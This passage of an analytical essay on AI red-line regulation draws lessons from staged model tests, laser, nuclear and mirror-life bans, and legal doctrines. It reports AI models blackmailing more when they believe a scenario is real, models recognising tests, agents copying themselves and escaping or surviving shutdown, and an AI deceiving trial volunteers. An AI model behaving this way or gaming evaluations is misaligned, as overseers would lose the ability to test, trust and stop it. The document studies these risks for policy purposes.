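It is more worrying if the system behaves well because it has noticed the test. Anthropic asked one of its models to consider first whether the email scenario was real. The model used blackmail in more than half of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in fewer than one in ten of those where it concluded that it was a test. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models not to take covert actions and reduced the rate about thirtyfold. The models also became more likely to mention that they were being tested, and further experiments suggested that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

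An agent's ability to recognise tests can greatly change their results. Suppose an agent copies itself without permission in 40 per cent of runs when it believes the situation is real, and in 2 per cent when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will see unauthorised copying in 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 per cent of runs. An agent that copies itself about 6 per cent of the time in every situation would produce almost the same result. The testers can separate the runs and find the difference only if the agents write down whether they suspect a test.

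Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. They can also try to find and suppress the patterns inside a model that accompany its recognition of a test. When Anthropic did this with a model it released in September 2025, the model's behaviour became somewhat worse. These methods make a good result more credible, but a sufficiently capable agent might still notice something the testers missed.

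A bad result from a staged test is usually more informative than a good one. It shows that the system will behave badly under at least one set of conditions, which is often enough to establish that a rule is needed or that an existing rule's wording has a gap. A good result doesn't show what the system would do under other conditions, so regulators should be especially cautious about using good results to raise the permitted limit on the 0-to-100 scale.

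Tests can also become dangerous. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a staged test that wasn't contained. The systems regulators most need to learn about are also the most likely to escape, so at some level of capability a red line might have to cover running the test itself.

Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, proposes measuring what a model tends to prioritise and setting red lines on those priorities. Lee argues that prohibitions on specific outputs are reactive, because people keep discovering new dangerous outputs and adding them to the list. Lee collected about 397,000 answers from seven models that had to choose between two values, two kinds of evidence or two sources of information. When security was one of the options, one model chose it about 97 per cent of the time, which crosses one of the proposed red lines.

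This takes fewer resources than staging a blackmail plot and doesn't depend on imagining every case. But Lee acknowledges that the link between these choices and what a model does in open-ended situations still needs validation. Many of the proposed lines are also based on comparison with the other models in the sample. A model that ranked power among its top five values would cross a line because all seven ranked it ninth or tenth. If the whole industry shifted in the same direction, thresholds recalibrated this way would shift too, but a red line should stay where it is.

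### Case law made for AI

A staged test produces facts but no ruling, and several academics have suggested ways to build up rulings for AI systems to follow. In 2023 Kevin Feng, Amy Zhang and others proposed a collection that would start with questions people ask AI systems. Experts would identify the features that matter in each question, a language model would generate variations, and members of the public would judge them. This is the justices' method with far more hypotheticals, although the judgments would be advice on how a system should respond and would have no legal force.

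*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes something closer to a legal system. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. The public would help write the principles, and an "AI Court" would interpret them and publish its rulings as precedents. Developers would have to use those precedents when training any frontier model for the court's jurisdiction. A model could then cite the precedents behind an answer, and people could argue that a precedent was wrong or that their situation was different.

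Most of the AI Court's cases would begin when someone complained that an AI system had violated a principle. Abiri gives the example of a lending system that rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Like any other court, this one would depend on actual breaches, so it would be much better at developing law on discrimination than on loss of control. To supply the missing cases, it would also have to accept staged tests. A regulator could submit the records of a test, the developer could dispute what they showed, and the judges could rule on whether the system's conduct would have crossed the line.

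Such a court would have to publish its precedents so that others could follow them. But if developers train models on published staged cases, the models will learn the answers and recognise similar tests more easily. Ordinary courts don't face this conflict. Testers would have to keep inventing unpublished cases to check whether a model had learned the principle or only the examples.

Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and asks readers to assume that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. He notes that constantly retraining models already in use isn't feasible, so a new precedent would mainly influence the next generation of models. This delay would matter for a red line because the regulator might have to withdraw the current model in the meantime.

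### Rehearsing the decision

Scenario exercises test the people who would have to decide. In June 2001 a group of former senior American officials took part in Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack. They quickly ran short of vaccine and disagreed about how much power state governors had to close their borders. Later that year the United States decided to buy enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, although the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters probably influenced that decision more. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought together officials and companies to rehearse their response to a security incident involving AI, and used the experience to write a guide on sharing information about such incidents.

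Both exercises were mainly about responding to an event. Organisers could use the same format to test a definition. They could give officials from several countries the story of the deceived employee one message at a time and ask them at each point whether a red line had been crossed. If the British and Chinese teams gave different answers, they would find out while they still had time to agree on wording. The exercise would also help with writing reporting rules by showing which facts officials need but can't get, such as whether any copies are still running.

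The participants can still give an answer in an exercise that they would not give in an emergency. Declaring a breach is easy when no company will lose a product and no ally will be offended. Governments also rarely publish the results of these exercises or promise to follow them, so later officials can decide the same case differently without having to explain why.

### What a real dispute adds

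Real litigants have a reason to find the weaknesses in each other's version of events. In the California lawsuit, OpenAI and the state have reason to examine every log that might show when the company knew it had lost control, whereas someone writing a hypothetical states when the company knew. Regulators who practise only on invented facts may write rules that depend on something nobody can prove, such as whether an agent intended to return the servers it rented. Staged tests are better in this respect, because investigators have to work out from incomplete records what an actual system did.

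Invented cases can reduce a problem Schauer saw in real ones, where judges mistake the striking features of one dispute for typical ones. A drafter who considers five kinds of copying at once is less likely to build the whole rule around the one that made the news. The risk is that all five reflect one person's imagination. Asking people with opposing interests to write the cases would help, as would starting from what agents have already done.

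A binding decision is easier to supply than contested facts. The definition of a precedent doesn't require the events to have happened. Legislators could pass a statute making examples they approved as binding as precedents, as the drafters of the Indian Penal Code came close to doing. A developer wanting to release a system that resembled an example of a forbidden system would then have to persuade a tribunal that it was different. Both sides would have evidence to contest and money at stake, and the tribunal would rule on a breach that had not occurred.

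## Have bans on catastrophic conduct been settled without a breach to learn from?

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people, although no army was known to have used one in battle. The text they agreed on was still specific enough to include an eyesight threshold.

### Lasers that blind

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the problem of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a portable one could burn the retina of a distant soldier who looked towards it. The law of war prohibited weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", but that is a general standard, and no tribunal had ruled on how it applied to lasers. US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that troops could lawfully use lasers against enemy soldiers. Supporters of this view often argued that blinding a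 soldier was less cruel than killing him. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagreed and held expert meetings between 1989 and 1991.

The drafters of the ban on blinding laser weapons had no case of the weapon being used, but they knew a great deal about the injury. Eye doctors knew from accidents what a laser does to the retina and that surgeons usually can't repair it, and other specialists described how adults cope with sudden blindness. The drafters also had a legal model in the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which states adopted because the bullets caused worse wounds than an army needed to stop a soldier. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the United States was developing one for use on a rifle. That year the United States dropped its opposition to a ban and cancelled the rifle laser.

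The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. The blindness must be irreversible and seriously disabling, and the drafters defined "seriously disabling" as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read from 200 feet.

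They made the ban this precise by leaving a lot out. It does not cover a laser built to destroy cameras that also happens to blind a gunner, a laser that blinds a soldier looking through binoculars, or a laser that dazzles people temporarily. It also does not stop a country from making and storing the prohibited weapons. Some supporters had wanted to ban deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but governments would not accept that.

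Disputes still arise over conduct close to what the protocol bans. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some Filipino crew members with a laser. China said it had used hand-held devices to measure the other ship's speed and distance. Whoever was right, the protocol does not cover temporary blindness, and lawyers on both sides could work that out from the text without a precedent. More than a hundred states have joined the protocol, and there appears to be no confirmed use of a prohibited laser in war.

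The protocol banning blinding lasers is a counterexample to the claim that red lines need breaches, but it was an easy case. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that it was a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons, partly because armies had little need for blinding lasers and could keep all other lasers.

### Deciding against the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because governments have sometimes badly wanted to use them. The norm against using them arose after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and everyone could see the results. Nobody thought of those attacks as breaking an established rule against nuclear weapons, and no government has broken the norm since it formed.

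The economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed this record in his 2005 Nobel lecture, thought that limits in war tend to settle where both sides can recognise them without negotiating. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas allowing some gas would require the two sides to agree on how much, where and against whom. "No nuclear weapons" is also easy to recognise, even though the physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be small. An enemy would treat the use of the smallest American warhead of the 1960s as a nuclear attack, although its power was roughly 10 to 20 tonnes of TNT and the largest conventional bombs reach about 11.

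In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions in several wars and argued that leaders gradually came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong, as well as unwise.

Korea shows how a decision not to use a weapon can serve as a kind of case to learn from. In late November 1950 Chinese troops drove the American-led UN forces into a long retreat. On 30 November President Truman told reporters that his government had always actively considered using the atomic bomb, and Britain's alarmed prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington. Truman told Attlee he hoped never to have to use it, and he didn't. His officials held back partly because they saw few good targets and wanted to save their limited stock of bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. They also feared a wider war, the anger of allies, and the reaction in Asia if Americans dropped the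 bomb on Asians again. The following autumn the Americans flew practice nuclear bombing runs over Korea and found that they could rarely locate large groups of enemy troops in time.

This has most of the parts of a decided case. It has facts, someone with the authority to decide, a decision and reasons. Later leaders who disliked it still had to deal with it, as judges do with a precedent. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that somehow they would have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, but Dulles conceded that they could not use the bomb given the state of world opinion.

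A court would have published its reasons, but Truman's reasons for not using the atomic bomb in Korea were mixed and mostly secret, so nobody could be sure what precedent his decision set. If he held back because bombs were scarce, the decision had little bearing on 1953, when the United States had more than a thousand, compared with about 300 in 1950. But the larger stockpile was irrelevant if he held back because he thought using the bomb was wrong.

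The main objection to Tannenwald's account is that deterrence or luck may explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The best evidence against deterrence alone is that American leaders did not use them in Vietnam, where the enemy had none, although they still had to consider how Moscow and Beijing would respond. Luck is harder to rule out, because even if the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, there would have been about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without any.

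Public opposition to using nuclear weapons also looks weaker than a taboo would suggest. In an experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about striking a terrorist weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to succeed than a conventional one, but around half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. Survey respondents carry no responsibility for the result, so leaders may be more cautious.

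When a government refrains from using nuclear weapons, observers also learn only that its need was not great enough, not how great a need would be. In 1996 the International Court of Justice left open whether a threat to a state's survival could make their use lawful. The norm has recently survived with little help from treaties. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and the main non-proliferation conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. In November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised dialogue, according to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026).

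### Mirror life, a limit with no case at all

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one yet, and in December 2024 thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* against doing so. They thought it would take at least another decade to become possible.

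Each step of their argument relied on observations of something other than mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and laboratory experiments had shown that mirror proteins resist the enzymes that cut up foreign proteins and provoke only a weak antibody response. People born without certain parts of the immune system suffer severe infections, which suggests what might happen if many parts failed to respond at once. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could not use most ordinary sugars, which might limit their growth, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. The scientists concluded that a mirror bacterium might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

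Nobody has observed the whole chain of events, and it could fail if mirror bacteria grew too slowly to compete or immune systems coped better than expected. The scientists proposed that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make one. Some of the scientists had been interested in building mirror cells themselves, and one, the biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards one and stopped, so the warning came partly from people who had something to give up.

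The scientists gave up relatively little, however. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The scientists said they wanted that research to continue.

Researchers discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. The researchers broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism but disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. These recommendations aren't binding, and no government appears to have agreed to a treaty on mirror life, so it is too early to call the ban settled. But scientists worked out roughly where the line should go before anyone had made a mirror organism.

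In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Under this principle, a government should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay could have irreversible consequences. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal content. Even if they are right, the principle gives states a reason to draw a red line but little guidance on where to draw it. The mirror-life scientists could define what to avoid because they knew which property made the organism dangerous. AI researchers disagree about whether there is such a property in AI, and what it would be.

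### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Nuclear weapons are the area where governments have come closest to agreeing on an AI red line without a breach. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", although no AI system had ever launched one.

There had been near misses with older machines. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An automatic system might have retaliated. Governments could therefore draw on a real event, even though it involved no AI and no breach.

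A year after Biden and Xi's statement, the UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect attacks, advise leaders and transmit orders. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and* (2025), states demand that people maintain control and oversight of all these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They also urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not independently start a decision to use the weapons.

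The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Most of them gave reasons other than opposition to human control over nuclear launches. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from a Singapore research school, reports that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for these systems. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first, and Pakistan thought the text left out some of the risks. The resolution quotes a commitment by Britain and France to human control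 and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told a UN committee in October 2026 that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. So at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted some version of the principle of human control.

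The differences between the versions would matter. Suppose an AI system tells a president that missiles are on their way, recommends a strike and gives her six minutes to decide, and she approves it. A person made the decision, so this probably satisfies the statement by Biden and Xi. The British and French wording also covers actions critical to informing the decision, and it is unclear whether anyone controlled those. Whether the case satisfies the resolution depends on what "control and oversight" mean, and RSIS notes that states have not yet defined either term.

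The most recent agreement is broader and vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear launch would surely count as a major action, but Bessent didn't mention one in the remarks Reuters reported. China's account, from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention military operations (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained which operations are major or how anyone would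 check compliance (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

An American and a Chinese expert published more precise proposals two months before the summit. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

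The United States also told a UN committee in October that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", its preferred term for AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. On 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the members' conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

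So governments have agreed on the core of this red line without a breach, but its boundaries are no clearer than those of many standards. Cases are also unlikely to clarify them, because nuclear command systems are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. If one government let an AI system do too much, other countries would probably not find out.

### Whether loss of control fits the pattern

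These limits are narrow and leave most of the surrounding technology alone. A weapons inspector can ask what a laser was built to do, and a biologist can tell a mirror cell from an ordinary one. Among the IDAIS red lines, the one on self-copying comes closest to being this narrow, and the one on power-seeking is vaguer. But the self-copying line covers even the ability to self-copy, and an agent that can write code and manage servers for its customers will often be able to copy itself too. That ability is much harder to separate from useful ones than blinding lasers were from rangefinders.

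Few actors can cross these lines. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of laboratories might eventually be able to make a mirror bacterium. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, which is encouraging, but this could change quickly. If one of them publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't take the copies back.

States also gave up fairly little by holding back, though nuclear non-use is a partial exception. A ban from 1899 suggests how much this matters. States agreed that year not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, before air raids were a serious part of war. When they tried to renew the ban in 1907, several major powers stayed out, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. The drafters had foreseen the conduct and described it well enough, but air attacks had become useful. People searching for successful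 prohibitions can easily overlook bans like this one, so the surviving examples make advance agreement look easier than it is.

Restraint on AI development could be very expensive. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said the same week that the United States had to stay ahead in the race. He saw no conflict with the agreement on military decisions, and he was probably right, because keeping a person in charge of a launch costs a government very little. Limiting how capable or independent AI systems may become would cost far more.

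One reason for optimism is that no company or government gains from losing control of its own AI system, whereas an army might have gained something by blinding its enemies with lasers. But each may believe its own system is safe. People who build a blinding laser or launch a missile generally know they are doing it, so they can comply by deciding not to. A developer could cross a loss-of-control line while sincerely trying to comply, as OpenAI's tests in July 2026 suggest. There would also be no record of restraint to serve as a case, because no one would have considered the breach and rejected it, as Truman did with the bomb.

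The red line on nuclear launches avoids this difficulty because it prohibits deliberately handing the launch decision to a machine. A government can't do that by accident, although it may come to rely on the machine's advice so heavily that human approval makes little difference.

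## Can the line be moved back to an earlier act that can safely be judged?

Companies don't choose to lose control of an AI system, so lawmakers could instead prohibit an earlier choice, connecting the system to the internet without testing its off switch. A court could then judge a company while its system was still under control, and courts would build up precedents about testing without waiting for a disaster.

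The law already has several ways to judge an act before any feared harm occurs. They differ in what someone has to prove and in how much later courts can learn from each case.

### An extradition that had not happened

In March 1985 someone stabbed Derek and Nancy Haysom to death at their home in Virginia. Their daughter's boyfriend, a German student named Jens Soering, later told police in England that he had taken part, and the United States asked Britain to extradite him for trial. Virginia had the death penalty. Soering argued that the years condemned prisoners spent awaiting execution there amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits.

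When the *Soering case* reached the European Court of Human Rights, Britain had not extradited Soering and no court had sentenced him. The judges acknowledged that they do not normally rule on potential violations, but they made an exception because the suffering he risked was serious and irreparable. The British government wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that he would be ill-treated, but the judges required only substantial grounds for believing that he faced a real risk of it. In July 1989 they ruled that extraditing him would violate Article 3, although they agreed that nobody could assume a capital murder conviction was even probable. Virginia then promised not to seek the death penalty, Britain extradited him, and a jury convicted him of two murders.

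The precedent concerns the decision to hand someone over, so later judges can compare such decisions without waiting to see what happens to anyone. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not deport a Sikh separatist to India, where he risked torture, even though it considered him a threat to national security. Ireland's Supreme Court used the "real risk" test in 2010 for a man wanted in Poland. With each case, officials learned more about which risks count and what evidence they need.

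A regulator could apply the Soering standard of proof to AI, since it allows a ruling on a harm that may well not happen. Comparable evidence would be harder to find. The judges inferred what might happen to Soering from the experience of prisoners already on Virginia's death row, who were spending six to eight years there on average. A regulator trying to prevent the first serious loss of control would have no earlier cases to use as evidence.

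### Orders to hold still

The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the court, asked Britain not to extradite Soering while his case was pending, and Britain waited. The International Court of Justice can make similar requests, called provisional measures, but for decades it was unclear whether states had to obey them. States often disregarded them, according to *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001).

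The ICJ's *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001) held for the first time that the court's interim orders are binding. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German brothers on death row in Arizona for a murder during an attempted bank robbery in 1982. The authorities had never told them that they could contact the German consulate. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued on 2 March, the day before Walter's execution date. On 3 March the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive, and Arizona executed him the same day. The judges ruled, by thirteen votes to two, that the United States had breached the order.

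The court's power to stop irreparable harm in advance got its legal force from a case in which it had failed to prevent that harm. This was possible because Walter LaGrand's death, though irreparable, left the court and both governments intact.

To obtain provisional measures, a state must show that the court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, that the order would protect those rights, that the harm to them would be irreparable, and that the risk is real and imminent. It does not have to prove its case. Georg Nolte, a judge on the court, writes that the court has "gradually identified" these conditions since 1951, which is how a standard is supposed to develop. But in *Declaration of Judge Nolte* (2024), he also criticized the court for recently rejecting a request without giving an explicit legal reason, and argued that such an order cannot serve as a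 precedent for the court's method. An AI regulator that ordered an emergency pause and kept its reasons secret would have the same problem.

Making these orders binding also seems to have changed how people use them. States had asked for provisional measures in 2 of the court's 40 cases by 1970 and in 60 of 164 by March 2024, according to Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*. Comparing requests before and after 2001, they found that the court granted fewer of them in full and more in part, which fits their theory that judges are more careful with orders that states must obey. Other changes in the court's caseload could explain some of this association. But a regulator with the power to halt a company's AI system might well become more reluctant to use that power as the consequences grew.

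### An injunction against the end of the world

Domestic courts can also forbid an act before it causes harm, through a preventive injunction, but they usually require more proof than the Strasbourg judges did. In a 2008 case about navy sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

Judges may also refuse to step in if the danger is distant. In 1885 an English judge declined to stop a chemical works from piling up waste beside a river, upstream of a paper mill. Foul liquid would eventually seep out and could ruin the paper, but not for some years, and by then somebody might have found a way to make it harmless. The mill's owner could sue again when the danger was closer. That was reasonable because anyone could watch the heap of waste. But if an AI system might try to escape, the danger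 could seem distant and the escape could still be complete within a weekend.

People have asked courts to prevent a global catastrophe. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had good reasons to think this was wrong, including that cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years. The judge never weighed those reasons because she decided she had no jurisdiction. An appeals court agreed in 2010, and the European Court of Human Rights refused a separate request for an emergency order. None of these courts ruled on how much risk to the whole planet is too much.

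The collider's critics sued over the disaster they feared, and no statute prohibited an earlier act by the physicists, whereas criminal law usually does prohibit an earlier act.

### Attempts and endangerment

A person who tries to rob a post office and fails has still committed a crime. In England, prosecutors must prove that the accused intended the full offence and did something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Judges have had to interpret that phrase. In 1990 they upheld a conviction for attempted murder against a man who had got into his victim's car and pointed a shotgun at him. A year later they cleared a man of attempted robbery, although police had arrested him a yard from a post office door with an imitation gun and a threatening note. In 1996 they quashed the attempted false imprisonment conviction of a man who had been found in a school with a knife, rope and masking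 tape but had not approached any pupil.

The judges found this line without needing a completed murder or kidnapping, though many people think they put it too late. The law of attempt would work much the same way for AI-enabled mass killing. Before anyone fell ill, a court could decide whether someone who had asked an AI system for a pathogen's recipe and ordered the equipment had gone beyond preparation.

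The law of attempt is of little use against loss of control, because developers don't intend it. Endangerment fits better, since prosecutors have to prove that someone created a risk, but not that they wanted the harm or that it happened. In the early 1990s, British inspectors found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in the cooling system of a Science Museum building in London. The museum argued that prosecutors had to show that bacteria had escaped into air the public could breathe. The Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possibility of danger was enough. Under the Act used in that case, once prosecutors have shown the risk, the defendant has to prove that it took every reasonably practicable precaution. IDAIS wants to place a similar burden on AI developers.

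Endangerment cases come up often because poorly maintained equipment is much more common than fatal outbreaks. But the judges in the Science Museum case also knew what legionnaires' disease does, and they knew from earlier deaths that cooling towers could spread it.

### From a disaster back to a drill

Lawmakers could look for an earlier place to draw the line on loss of control by starting with the disaster and working backward through each step that had to come before it.

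1. Thousands of copies of an AI agent are running on machines that nobody responsible for it can reach.
2. Before that, the agent copied itself out of its developer's network faster than the operators could stop it.
3. Before that, the operators gave the stop command and some of the copies kept running.
4. Before that, the developer connected the agent to the internet without ever checking that the command reached every copy.

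By the second step there may be nobody left who can enforce a ruling. At the fourth step, the agent has done nothing wrong and the developer can disconnect it in a minute. The rule could say: "Nobody may give internet access to an AI agent that can copy itself unless, in the past thirty days, they have stopped every running copy within ten minutes in a supervised drill." It prohibits a dangerous ability without a safeguard, so the lack of a drill counts as a breach. The EU's AI Act has a related rule. Druzin and colleagues note that the Act does not address AI systems escaping human control but does require that people can safely deactivate certain systems. They doubt how well this would work in practice.

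If thirty developers each ran a drill every month and one drill in twenty failed, regulators would have eighteen failures a year to examine. Some would be easy. Others would raise questions that the drafters had not considered:

- A developer stops 4,998 copies out of 5,000 and says the other two were on a broken machine.
- Every copy stops on time, but a scheduled task restarts one of them twenty minutes later.
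- The developer can stop the copies on its own servers but not those that customers run on theirs.
- The agent had read an email about the drill and might have behaved differently without it.

A few years of rulings would settle what "every running copy" means. The cases would recur and be easy to compare, investigators could tell whose agent was involved, and the courts would be in no danger. Drills would also be frequent enough to meet Kaplow's test for writing the details into a rule once early cases had revealed them.

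Visibility would be the hardest condition to meet. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether companies would release AI systems capable of speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. A regulator that checked only commercial products would miss systems kept in-house, so the rule would have to cover internal use and give inspectors the right to attend a drill.

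### Making small accidents expensive

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to use accidents that companies can survive. His article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from a problem Kotowski and colleagues noted, which is that a firm has too little reason to fear a lawsuit over a massive harm it could never pay for. No insurer could cover the loss either.

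Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an uninsurable one. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and they fall ill. The company can compensate them, but a system that deceives people to reach its goals might do something much worse if it had more power. The extra damages would make the company pay for taking that risk.

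If the probabilities are known, the punitive damages are easy to calculate. Suppose a product causes $10 million of ordinary harm a year and has a 1 in a million chance each year of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year, so to make the company bear it, courts would have to add $10 of punitive damages to every $1 of ordinary damages. They would have to add $1 if the chance were 1 in 10 million, and $100 if it were 1 in 100,000.

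The proposal is most open to criticism for making the award depend almost entirely on a court's figure for a risk that experts estimate very differently. American law also usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. Weil accepts that courts or legislators would have to change the law.

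The incentives could also go wrong, because a company whose systems failed often and visibly would pay heavily, while one whose systems behaved perfectly until they failed completely would pay nothing. The method works best when the precautions that prevent small harms also prevent large ones. Teaching an AI system not to deceive volunteers might prevent both, unless the system only learned to deceive them more skilfully.

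Still, each judgment would set a precedent about what warning signs look like, and the company and the victim would both have a reason to argue about those signs. A drill can only test for failures that somebody has thought of, so an accident may reveal one that drills would miss.

### When the earlier act drifts from the danger

Every precursor rule depends on a link between the earlier act and the disaster. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from leading AI companies and universities, about red lines for AI systems that do AI research. The researchers were divided, and even supporters of red lines saw difficulties, above all what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher told them that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement"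 addresses the worry directly, but nobody can measure it. A ban on exceeding a set score on a particular test is measurable, but a system could exceed the score without being dangerous or be dangerous without exceeding it.

Another participant warned that red lines could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A participant who had worked at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research.

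These interviews are better evidence about the arguments than about how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and the interviews took place before the breakouts of 2026. A reporting rule also needs a trigger, so the preference for transparency doesn't remove the specification problem.

The EU's AI Act already draws a line of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of training computation is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less of it. The drafters expected the threshold to need changing, so they sensibly let the European Commission adjust it without a new law.

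Suppose a hundred agents are online for a year and twenty of them have skipped the shutdown drill. If skipping it raises an agent's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, full compliance would cut the chance of at least one disaster from about 2.8 per cent to 1 per cent. But if drilled agents are nearly as dangerous, at 9 in 10,000, full compliance would only cut it from 8.8 to 8.6 per cent. This could happen if the agents that cooperate in drills are the ones most likely to resist a real shutdown.

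Eighteen rulings a year would define "drill" very precisely, but they would be the same whether or not drills prevent disasters, so they couldn't help anyone find out. Courts can learn from precedent what counts as the earlier act, but the reason for prohibiting it has to come from somewhere else.

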